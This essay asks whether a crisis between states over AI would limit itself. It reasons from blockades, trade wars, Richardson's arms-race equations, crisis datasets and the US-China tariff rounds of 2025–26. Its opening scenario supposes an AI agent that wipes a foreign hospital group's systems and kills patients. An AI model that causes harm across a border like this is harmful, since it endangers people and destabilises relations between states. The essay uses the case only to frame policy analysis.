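# Would an AI crisis between states limit itself, as chokepoint crises and trade wars are said to do?

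## What would it mean for an AI crisis to limit itself?

An international crisis is a confrontation in which governments see a threat to something they value, have little time to respond and face a higher risk of war. Some crises end in fighting, and others end when one government gives way. A crisis is self-limiting if the pressures it creates, such as interrupted trade, expense or fear, lead both governments to step back before either is defeated or a general war begins. The opposite is runaway escalation, in which each side's response provokes a larger one and these pressures don't stop it in time.

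An AI crisis could start if an AI system did serious harm across a border, or if two states raced so hard to build more capable AI that one of them decided it could not accept coming second. Some people expect the shock to make both governments more cautious. Others expect each move to provoke a bigger one. Great powers have not yet had an AI crisis that could test either view, so the best available evidence comes from blockades, embargoes and trade wars, in which each side can also hurt the other badly without much shooting. This is an argument by analogy, and some features of those contests apply to AI better than others.

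Suppose a company in Country A releases an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. The agent enters the network of a hospital group in Country B, a rival, and wipes the systems that schedule surgery and dispense drugs. Patients die. The company blames a maintenance job that went wrong. Country B's intelligence service finds evidence that fits an accident and a disguised attack equally well. Nobody yet knows which it was, and Country B's government has a few days to respond.

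*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise on a similar problem, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The exercise opened with a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players' response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Those who suspected China spoke of an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad coalition, and if a rogue AI was, they wanted Beijing's immediate help to lock down networks. They judged that the United States could not mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating suspect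 data centres. The exercise was small and nobody played the Chinese government, so it does not show how Beijing would have interpreted an American mobilisation.

### Escalation, chokepoints and outcomes

Escalation is a move that raises the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict above what the other side had been facing. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, adds that the rise has to cross a line that at least one participant thinks important. Country A may regard the hospital failure as a software fault, while Country B regards it as an attack on its patients. The study also distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent and accidental escalation, and in the hospital case Country B cannot tell which kind it faces.

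A chokepoint is a narrow passage, or a supplier with few substitutes, whose closure hurts many others at once. Much of the hope that crises will limit themselves rests on chokepoints. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Geo-economics and the new logic of MAD* (2026), Katharina Klotz argues that the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, gave Iran a deterrent, and that rare earth minerals did the same for China. Klotz compares threats by multiplying harm by likelihood. To use invented figures, if a nuclear strike had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance and a month-long blockade a 10 per cent chance, and the strike did 100 times the damage, the expected harm would be equal. Klotz acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that a blockade is likely because it is cheap to start and easy to reverse, so both sides will be tempted to use it even though both fear it.

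The hospital case lacks this symmetry at first, because all the early losses fall on Country B, and Country A suffers losses only if Country B inflicts them.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) lean the opposite way from Klotz. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, they examine how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They argue that AI increases the pressure to escalate and weakens traditional restraints, by shortening the time for decisions and corrupting the information rivals rely on when they talk. Their ratings of these effects are judgements based on history and published research, and they allow that AI tools for crisis management could offset part of the damage.

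To test such expectations against cases, one needs outcomes that an outsider can check. Four will do:

- The crisis settles. Both sides lift the measures they took, whether blockades, tariffs, sanctions or cyber operations, and neither brings them back within a year. (The year is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary.)
- It freezes. The measures stop growing but stay in force, or a truce merely suspends them.
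- It recurs. The same governments resume the confrontation over the same dispute after a settlement or a freeze.
- It becomes war. The two armed forces fight each other in earnest; political scientists often draw the line at 1,000 battle deaths.

A case can pass through several of these, so the label should be dated. The Hormuz crisis of 2026, for example, began during a war and was still unresolved in December. If Country A capitulates, the crisis is settled by defeat, which does not count as self-limitation. A freeze counts in part, because something stopped the escalation but the dispute remains.

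### Incidents and races

An AI incident is a single event with a date and identifiable victims, while an AI race is a continuing competition to reach more capable AI first, in which each side fears coming second. Restraint may work in an incident but fail in a race, because a state gives up different things by stepping back. After the hospital failure, Country A can hand over the agent's logs, pay compensation and prosecute the company, and it loses little by doing so. The channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up, for warning each other of serious AI incidents, suits that kind of problem. In a race, a government that pauses gives up ground it may never recover, and the danger it avoids is distant and shared with everyone.

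The end of a race is also harder to see. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists five races identified by earlier writers: to build artificial general intelligence, to spread AI through the economy, to dominate the world's AI supply, to apply AI in armies and intelligence services, and to keep competition from dragging safety standards down. Jackson notes that some analysts now question whether any of these races has a clear finish line, and warns against treating any of them purely as a sprint to a prize, since the benefits would arrive over time and damaging incidents would reduce them. Jackson also expects such incidents to become normal. If so, governments might learn to handle them routinely, as they do industrial accidents, or they might see a string of them during a race as a deliberate campaign.

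### Firmness and fear

Should Country B hit back? Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two pictures of how wars start, and they give opposite advice.

In the deterrence view, which Jervis ties to the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight. Concessions reinforce this mistake because the aggressor takes them for weakness and asks for more, so other states have to respond firmly to stop it. On this view, Country B should retaliate for the hospitals, since a mild reply would lead Country A to believe that its agents can operate abroad without consequences.

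In the spiral picture, which Jervis ties to the First World War, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and each threat confirms the other's fear and prompts threats in return. Country A would know that the agent had malfunctioned, so it would see retaliation as proof that Country B had been waiting for a pretext.

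Jervis thought that people who argue over these pictures disagree mostly about the rival's intentions and hardly at all about theory. A set of MIT course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lists questions to ask about the rival. Is it an aggressor, and does it think of itself as one? Are its claims legitimate, and does it believe they are? How strong is it? Would a concession help it take more later? The last question matters especially for AI, because advanced chips or a stolen model can help a state build its next model, while an apology for a hospital accident gives it no such advantage.

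Jervis himself says that both pictures only roughly fit the wars that inspired them; Hitler, for example, would have fought even with a correct view of his enemies. Mounting hostility also doesn't prove that a spiral is at work. The United States and Japan traded ever harsher measures through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but Jervis thought these exchanges mostly reflected a real clash over China that no reassurance would have removed. Still, he judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because they think their own motives are obvious and notice a rival's threats more readily than its quiet concessions. The stakes also grow during a quarrel, since retreat hurts a government more once it has spent money and prestige.

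### Richardson's equations

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, had already put that idea into mathematics. Let x and y be the levels of armament, or more loosely of hostile effort, of two states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

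The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the levels change. k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to its rival, a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own effort holds it back, and g and h represent standing grievances, or goodwill when negative. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the central result that the two levels settle at steady values when ab exceeds kl and have no stable resting point when kl exceeds ab.

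If y rises by 1 and stays there, x eventually rises by k/a, which would in turn move y by l/b times as much. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the change by kl/ab, so successive changes shrink if kl/ab is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

If k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, each lap returns a quarter of the push, and both states settle at 2, where 0.5x − x + 1 = 0. If k and l rise to 1.2 and the other values stay the same, each lap returns 1.44 times the push, and effort grows without limit. When both states start from zero, each one's level changes as follows.

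| Time units elapsed | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 268 |

This gives self-limitation an exact meaning and separates incidents from races. An incident is a sudden jump in one state's level. If the milder pair is at rest at 2 and the hospital failure pushes Country B up to 6, Country A rises to a peak of about 2.8 roughly one time unit later, and then both return to 2. A race is closer to a lasting change in the coefficients. If fear of coming second pushes k and l high enough, there is no resting level to return to. Doubling the grievances, g and h, in the milder pair raises the resting level from 2 to 4 but does not change its stability.

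Goodwill doesn't guarantee that a crisis will limit itself either. If k and l stay at 1.2 but both states are content, with g = h = −1, there is a tipping point at 5. Hostility fades if an incident leaves both states at 4, but grows without limit if it leaves them at 6, even though neither wanted anything from the other. Richardson thought Europe had crossed such a point before 1914. He estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would just have offset £195 million a year of defence spending by France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. They spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The straight line behind his estimate fits the data very well, but it is based on only four points.

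So far restraint has acted at once. In practice a government feels the effects of its own moves late, when the bills, shortages and complaints come in. Suppose that in the milder pair the braking terms depend on x and y as they stood some time ago, while reactions to the rival stay immediate. The pair still settles if the delay is shorter than about 1.2 time units. With a longer delay, the braking starts too late and lasts too long, and the two levels swing above and below 2 by growing amounts. Stronger braking lowers this limit, to about 0.7 when a = b = 2.

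Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, analyze the case where reaction and restraint are equally delayed. For the same numbers, their formula puts the limit on the delay at about 1.05, a third of the limit in an earlier analysis, and they prove that a longer delay never restores stability. They conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the widening swings in the simple equations may level off into a steady cycle in the fuller version, where responses are no longer proportional.

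The limit's length in days depends on the time unit, which is roughly how long restraint alone would take to remove most of a state's hostile effort. For rearmament the unit might be a year, so the limit of 1.2 units would be over fourteen months. For network attacks it might be a day, so the limit would be about 29 hours. Sanctions take months to hurt the country that imposes them.

### What the equations leave out

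Nobody in Richardson's model makes decisions. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith 2020) quotes Richardson as saying that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but a crisis limits itself by making people stop to think. The model's coefficients are fixed, so a frightening week cannot make leaders more careful. It has no deadlines or mediators. Only the burden of its own effort restrains a state, because the model leaves out the harm its rival does to it. Each state also sees the other's level perfectly, whereas Country B does not know who struck its hospitals. The model leaves out war as well, so unlimited growth could end in bankruptcy as easily as in fighting.

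Third parties also undermine this result. Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair of them is stable. This matters for AI because several states and a handful of companies are all watching one another.

The evidence for the equations is thin. Smith reports that most surveys find little sign of such steady relations in military budgets. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. Even a perfect fit would leave doubt about whether two states were reacting to each other, because their budgets can rise together for domestic reasons or because both fear a third state. The equations are best used to ask what would have to be true of k, a and the delay for a crisis to die down, and they cannot forecast whether one will.

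Richardson would probably have agreed. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he called the treatment a caricature and added another motive, submissiveness, for rivals that weapons intimidate rather than provoke. He counted only three great arms races, two that had ended in world wars and one still under way, and thought these were too few for statistics to settle anything.

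## How often do such crises end without war, and how far can the record be trusted?

Richardson had three arms races to count, while researchers who study crises have hundreds of cases. Most of those crises stopped short of full-scale war, which is the best evidence that crises tend to limit themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers counted as a crisis and which confrontations are missing from their lists.

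The standard list of crises is the International Crisis Behavior Project's, which political scientists began compiling in 1975. Its latest release, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. The project counts a confrontation as a crisis if at least one government perceives a threat, a shortage of time and a danger of fighting.

*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003) grades each crisis on a four-step scale: no violence, minor clashes, serious clashes and full-scale war. It places the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 under serious clashes, so a crisis can end "without war" after months of shelling. The project dates the end of a crisis to the day when the last government feels the threat, the time pressure and the danger falling back towards normal, so a crisis can also end with the dispute unsettled. Some crises on the list broke out during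 a war, as the Hormuz crisis did, and it makes little sense to ask whether those avoided one. Any single percentage for crises that ended without war depends on how these cases are counted.

The list is also a poor match for trade wars and accidents, because many of those never made leaders expect a fight. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) identified such cases as near crises, which have the threat and the limited time but lack the heightened chance of fighting. They found 86 between 1918 and 2015 that never grew into full crises, against 476 full crises in the same years. The 86 include an American tariff dispute with the Common Market in 1964, the American embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, the Toshiba affair over Japanese machine tools sold to the Soviet Union, and the shooting down of two civilian airliners, one by Soviet forces in 1983 and one by the US Navy in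 1988. The hospital failure looks more like these than like the average full crisis.

Counting near crises makes the record look better. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the 476 crises had become wars, adding the near crises would lower the share to 17 per cent. But that improvement is partly circular, since these cases are classed as near crises because leaders did not expect fighting. Measuring how often deadly accidents lead to war would require counting all of them, including any that a government took for an attack. Iakhnis and James warn of a similar selection problem with full crises, since a researcher who looks only at those is studying cases that have already escalated a good deal.

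In work listed by the International Crisis Behavior Project, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld counted 109 one-sided crises up to 1994, in which one government believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. States behaved significantly differently in these than when both sides were alarmed. The hospital case could also be one-sided, since Country A might be dealing with what it takes for a software fault and not know it is in a crisis.

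### What happens after the first move

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They divided the start of each crisis into three moves (the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply) and recorded whether each move was violent. They tested 18 hypotheses about when one side's conduct would lead the other to respond peacefully.

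Five of the 18 hypotheses held up, and all five concern restraint. Defenders were likelier to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger spent heavily on its armed forces or had many allies, presumably because its restraint did not look like weakness. States also tended to answer restraint with restraint when their own ally had many other alliances to look after, as did challengers with good human rights records at home. All four hypotheses that a violent move by a democracy or a stable government could draw a peaceful answer failed. That is some evidence against hitting hard early to end a crisis quickly, but it is not strong, because the 300 crises are spread thinly across eight combinations of three moves with two options each. About one of the 18 tests would also succeed by chance at the usual 5 per cent standard.

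Beardsley and colleagues also conclude that states are most likely to answer restraint with restraint, and violence with violence, when neither side fears grave damage or a threat to its existence. A contained AI incident would meet this condition, so Country B's first response would matter a great deal. In a race where each government thinks its survival depends on winning, a friendly gesture would be less likely to be returned.

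*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) codes the moves in 475 crises, from raising an alert to releasing captives, and estimates whether each kind of move tended to shorten or lengthen the rest of the crisis. It finds support for neither the deterrence model nor the spiral model in its classic form. The same move, such as mobilising troops on a border, can be followed by calm in one crisis and by escalation in another. Crisis length is an imperfect measure of self-limitation, though, because a quick conquest also makes a crisis short.

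### Do sanctions replace force or lead to it?

Governments often choose sanctions to avoid fighting, but Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that after one state imposed sanctions on another, a militarised dispute between the two (a threat, display or use of force) became significantly more likely. Sanctions could prevent fighting if the sender's willingness to bear costs convinced the target that it was serious. The increase in risk was greatest when a democracy imposed the sanctions. Democratic leaders commit themselves in public but come under pressure at home to design sanctions that cost their own side nothing, so the target learns little about their resolve. Peterson and Drury, in *Sanctioning Violence* (2011), found that sanctioned states were also more likely to end up in militarised disputes with countries that had not imposed the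 sanctions.

Two kinds of selection complicate these results, and it is hard to say by how much. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that states are more willing to use economic coercion against rivals with whom they expect frequent conflict. Hostile pairs would then both sanction and fight more, even if sanctions caused no fighting. Targets inclined to give in also tend to do so when threatened, so the sanctions that researchers observe fall mostly on stubborn targets. The debate continues. Zeng, in *Tools of the Weak?*, contrasts the view that sanctions show resolve with the view that, because states avoid hurting themselves, sanctions reveal weakness and so invite a military challenge.

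A cautious reading is that sanctions in an AI crisis don't prove that a government has chosen a peaceful response. Country B might cut off trade in chips after the hospital deaths and intend this as a mild response, but the targets of past sanctions have often escalated.

### Why a good record may mislead

The historical record cannot include a crisis that left nobody to write about it. If each great-power crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that nobody survives, there would be an 82 per cent chance that historians still existed after twenty crises. If the risk were 10 per cent per crisis, that chance would be 12 per cent. In either case, any surviving historians would find that no past crisis had led to such a war. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence that the risk is lower, but survivors certainly cannot infer the risk directly from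 their past. This distortion matters only for the very worst outcomes, since wars like those of 1914 and 1939 left plenty of people to record them.

States also choose many of their confrontations. Beardsley and colleagues point out that a challenger has already weighed the defender's visible strength before it makes its first move. The record may therefore omit the disputes that looked most likely to escalate, because potential challengers decided not to start them. Nobody chooses an AI accident, so one could affect any pair of states, including a pair that had carefully avoided provoking each other. But an accident has no aggressor pursuing a goal, which should make it easier to settle, provided the victims believe it was an accident.

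Direct confrontations between nuclear powers are also rare, so any run of good outcomes is short and consistent with a wide range of risks. If twenty such crises had passed without general war, the true risk could still be as high as about 14 per cent per crisis, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Much lower risks still add up. If each crisis carries a 3 per cent chance of general war, the chance of getting through twenty without one is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 per cent. Twenty crises therefore carry about a 46 per cent chance of at least one general war, although each alone would look safe enough and the most likely number of wars is still zero.

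This sum assumes that the crises are independent and equally dangerous. People who expect crises to limit themselves would deny that, because they think leaders learn from a fright. If the risk starts at 3 per cent and falls by a tenth after each crisis, the cumulative risk over twenty crises is about 23 per cent, and it never passes 27 per cent however many follow. Learning of that kind would cap a long-run risk that would otherwise approach certainty, but it would have to survive changes of leader and of technology.

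### Low pressure or good brakes?

Kempkey and colleagues make a related argument about the Cold War. To estimate how likely a smaller war is to turn into a war between great powers, they multiply four things: how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody manages to relieve the pressure (one minus the de-escalation rate).

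None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The pressure to escalate may have been low, or it may have been high and the superpowers relieved it every time. The difference matters once something weakens their ability to relieve it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Gentle crises, poor brakes | Dangerous crises, good brakes |
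|---|---|---|
| Share of crises in which serious pressure builds | 2% | 50% |
| Share of those that someone defuses | 50% | 98% |
| Chance of war per crisis | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of war if the defused share falls by 8 points | 1.2% | 5% |

The cases in the two columns would produce much the same historical record, but only the second becomes five times as dangerous when the restraints on escalation weaken slightly.

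Kempkey and colleagues think the Cold War belongs in the second column. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Because Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base were put on alert in a rush, a single crew could physically launch them, though it had no authority to do so. The political scientist Paul Huth examined 58 cases in which a great power promised to defend an ally, and in 41 per cent of them the adversary escalated anyway.

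These facts support the argument unevenly. Officers ruled out every false alarm, which could mean that the danger was great and the checks were excellent, or that the alarms posed little danger. The failures Huth records were failures to protect an ally, which is very different from a war between superpowers. And if no war ever happened, the de-escalation rate is 100 per cent whatever the pressure was, so nobody can separate the two rates by looking at outcomes. The case has to rest on evidence about near misses, which people will continue to interpret both ways.

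Even the count of zero great-power wars during the Cold War depends on who counts as a great power. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as the closest call, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight openly. The Correlates of War project, a standard dataset on wars, classes China as a major power from 1950, and by that definition the Korean War was a great-power war.

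The argument is still useful for AI because it draws attention to what restrained past crises. Kempkey and colleagues think the restraints were channels of communication built up over decades, hours to decide, some freedom for patrons to disown what their proxies did, and a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines. They think AI is somewhat likely to weaken these restraints, though they allow that the overall effect may be small.

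### Reasoning from analogy

All of this uses one kind of crisis to predict another, and scholars of foreign policy have long been wary of doing so. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to send ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that historical comparisons shaped the decision and were not just used to justify it in public. Officials used them to judge what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and how likely they were to succeed. Most senior officials compared Vietnam with Korea and Munich, which resembled it on the surface, and continued to do so after a colleague pointed out the differences. One official made a better comparison, with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, but failed to persuade the others.

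Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986), thought people would go on using analogies whatever scholars told them, and tried to teach officials to use them properly. Their method is simple enough to use in a crisis. Officials write down what is known, unclear and presumed, then list the similarities and differences between the old case and the new one before drawing any lesson. The hospital failure and the two airliner cases all involve dead civilians, a rival state and a dispute over intent. The differences are more instructive. Once the airliners had come down, investigators could establish whose forces had fired, and the missile could not fire again by itself. In the hospital case, Country B may never learn who directed the agent, and copies of it may still be running.

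People most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. The usual complaint is that the two technologies differ too much: AI is software, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals thinkable, because serious people in the 1940s proposed international control of atomic energy. We can learn even from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI, if we can explain why it would not.

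That defence is persuasive for the uses it covers, but forecasting is not one of them. Old cases can help predict whether an AI crisis would end by itself only if they resemble it in the features that made them stop. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so it probably leaned towards writers who already found the analogy useful. Hatz does report those writers' warnings that history doesn't show what would otherwise have happened, and that the nuclear age is a sample of one. Blockades, embargoes and trade wars are less affected by the second problem, because there have been many of them and they have ended in different ways, so one can at least compare those that settled with those that did not.

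## Does shared economic pain stop a trade war or an embargo?

Tariffs and embargoes cost both sides money, which is the main reason people expect these conflicts to end on their own. A new tariff or export ban hurts particular groups, such as importers, farmers who sell abroad, or factories that need a foreign part, and they press their government for relief. Leaders who worry about votes, the stock market or the support of big firms then look for a settlement, and they can reach one if the rival government is under similar pressure.

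Sometimes the harm to the country imposing a tariff is enough to make it hold back. Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly find other buyers. But *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) cites an estimate that a 25 per cent American tariff on Canadian goods would cost American households about $700 each. The Trump administration announced a tariff at that rate in 2025, then exempted most Canadian imports. By December the effective rate was 3.1 per cent.

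This process can fail in several ways. The people who suffer may have no influence over the government, or they may demand revenge instead of a deal. The pain may arrive after leaders have staked their reputations on winning. If only one side suffers, the contest ends when that side gives way.

### Weaponised interdependence

Liberal scholars of trade have tended to assume that countries would share the economic pain. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks make countries depend on one another, which weakens attempts at coercion. Nye later applied the idea to cyberspace, arguing that states with entangled economies and computer systems are less likely to launch attacks that would also damage themselves.

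Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that large networks tend to grow hubs, a few points through which most traffic passes. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about its rivals, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut rivals off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run the hub. The United States and its allies together could both monitor rivals and cut them off in financial messaging. Washington could also monitor rivals through the internet, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions for making firms shut other countries out.

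If Farrell and Newman are right, how much two countries trade is a poor guide to who would suffer if they stopped. Fishman makes a similar point about tariffs. The United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, so a country that lost the whole American market could still sell to the rest of the world. China's exports to the United States fell sharply in 2025 while its total exports set a record.

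Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are very different. China refines about 90 per cent of them, and earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one of them, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. That seems high for a single metal. But even if the estimate were fifty times too high, the American loss would be more than three times China's 2024 earnings from these exports.

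The United States can use chips as a similar weapon, since one American company, Nvidia, has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. When each side has a one-sided weapon, the economic pain can still be shared, provided that both governments feel it during the same crisis.

### The United States and China, 2025–26

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 per cent already in force over the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China retaliated with its own tariffs, and both sides kept raising them. According to the World Economic Forum's timeline, China's additional tariffs rose to 84 per cent on 10 April and 125 per cent on 12 April. The American total was 145 per cent by then. A professor quoted by Fortune (2025) thought such rates would prevent most direct trade.

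China also restricted exports of rare earths that month. Within weeks, Fishman reports, Ford had temporarily closed a factory because it lacked magnets, and the missile maker Raytheon was searching for a mineral it needed. On 12 May, in Geneva, the two governments cut their newest tariffs from 125 to 10 per cent for 90 days. Talks in London then produced limited concessions on rare earths. By August Washington was again allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of Cold War export controls and their American successors.

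The second round began with an apparently technical change, the US affiliates rule, which DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) dates to 29 September. The United States keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology, and some of them had been buying through subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced licensing rules for rare earths that also covered products outside China containing Chinese material. Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell's newsletter, described this as a close copy of American methods, because Washington had already claimed authority over chips made abroad with its technology.

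Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and its new port fees for a year. It also halved the fentanyl tariff, which lowered its overall tariff on Chinese goods from about 57 to 47 per cent, VOVWorld reported. China suspended its October controls for a year. It kept a 10 per cent tariff on American goods but suspended a further 24 per cent.

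The two rounds lasted 40 and 31 days from the first American move to the truce. Economic pain evidently can stop a trade war quickly, but it is less clear that shared pain stopped these two rounds. In Fishman's account, Washington retreated both times, withdrawing the affiliates rule and then easing its limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips, because the White House backs down whenever markets dip. China also made concessions, including dropping its new controls and promising to buy soybeans, but it had less reason to hurry.

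Not all the later easing came from economic pain either. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the administration replaced them with a 15 per cent global tariff. According to China Briefing, this lowered the trade-weighted average American tariff on Chinese goods from 36.8 to 29.7 per cent.

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but in September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. He thought China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Washington summit that month, which also took up AI incidents, produced a plan for tariff cuts on $60 billion of trade. The plan was still unfinished in November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends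 US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). China also said it was watching Washington's plans to replace the cancelled tariffs under a different law and would adjust its own tariffs accordingly. A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States stays suspended until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

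The crisis froze in May 2025, recurred in September and froze again in October. Tariffs stopped rising once they hurt, but both governments went on adding controls on AI. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with limits on deploying restricted models overseas, though it exempted use through websites and apps. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China.

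### The tariff war of the 1930s

Congress debated the Smoot-Hawley tariff for well over a year, and 35 countries and colonies had officially complained to the United States by the autumn of 1929. President Herbert Hoover signed the act anyway on 17 June 1930, and it raised the average duty on taxable imports by about six percentage points. Canada, which sent 43 per cent of its exports to the United States, put extra duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of American sales to Canada. Italy raised its duties on cars by 100 to 167 per cent.

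Economists long thought that retaliation against the Smoot-Hawley tariff mattered little, because the Great Depression was destroying trade anyway. Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider, in *The Smoot-Hawley trade war*, separated the two effects using quarterly trade figures for 99 countries. They tested whether retaliating countries cut their purchases from the United States by more than the general slumps in their imports and in American exports would predict. They found that American exports to retaliating countries fell by 28 to 32 per cent, and that the retaliators lost 8 to 16 per cent of their total gains from trade. In their earlier working paper, Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2021) estimated that America's most important exports to those markets, especially cars, fell by a further 33 per cent. Even countries that had protested without openly retaliating bought 15 to 22 per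 cent less from the United States.

Both sides were clearly hurt, but the law stood for four years. One reason is that the Depression hid the damage. The economic historian Douglas Irwin, cited by Mitchener and colleagues, calculated that American imports would have fallen by 31.9 per cent between mid-1930 and the third quarter of 1932 even with unchanged tariff rates. They actually fell by 41.2 per cent. A manufacturer who lost a foreign customer could not easily tell whether the tariff or the slump was to blame. Another reason is that trade was less than a tenth of American income.

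Politics slowed the tariff's reversal further. Irwin (2017), in *The New Deal and Reciprocal Trade Agreements, 1932-1943*, recounts that the Republicans defended the tariff in the 1932 election and that Hoover warned grass would grow in city streets if anyone lowered it. Franklin Roosevelt called the rates outrageous but backed away when opponents demanded to know which ones he would cut. Once in office, he put domestic recovery first. The reversal began only with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which Roosevelt signed on 12 June 1934, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Act let the president cut duties in deals with other countries, so Congress no longer had to vote on each rate under pressure from local producers.

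Pressure at home did not always favour peace, either. Mitchener and colleagues found that more democratic countries were likelier to protest or retaliate, and they think lobbying by exporters may explain it. If so, the groups that were supposed to press for a settlement were in many places pressing for confrontation, which is a problem for the mechanism. A country's dependence on the American market also made no reliable difference to its response.

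### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Arab oil producers agreed on 17 October to cut output by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also stopped shipments to the United States, which was sending Israel arms, and later to the Netherlands. The price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January. The economic pain in the United States came early, was visible in the queues for petrol, and was politically dangerous.

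The Arab oil embargo did change some policies. European governments and Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position, and US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger worked hard for a partial Israeli withdrawal near the Suez Canal, which Israel and Egypt agreed to in January 1974. But when most of the Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, Israel still held nearly all the land it had taken in 1967.

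The exporters were earning more from less oil because the price had risen so steeply, so financial losses did not make them end the embargo. Their leverage was weaker than it looked, though, because oil companies rerouted tankers and spread the shortage among all importers, including those the exporters considered friends. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted Washington to keep brokering Israeli withdrawals, and Saudi Arabia relied on American protection. The embargo ended without a wider war mainly because continuing it would have put relations with Washington at risk. The exporters did have something to lose, but it had little to do with trade.

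### Whose pain, and how soon?

| | US–China, 2025 | Smoot-Hawley, 1930–34 | Oil embargo, 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did deciders feel it? | Yes, through markets and factories | Weakly, since Congress answered to protected industries | In Washington, yes |
| How soon? | Weeks | Months, and hard to separate from the slump | Weeks |
| On both sides? | Yes, but unevenly | Yes | No, exporters earned more |
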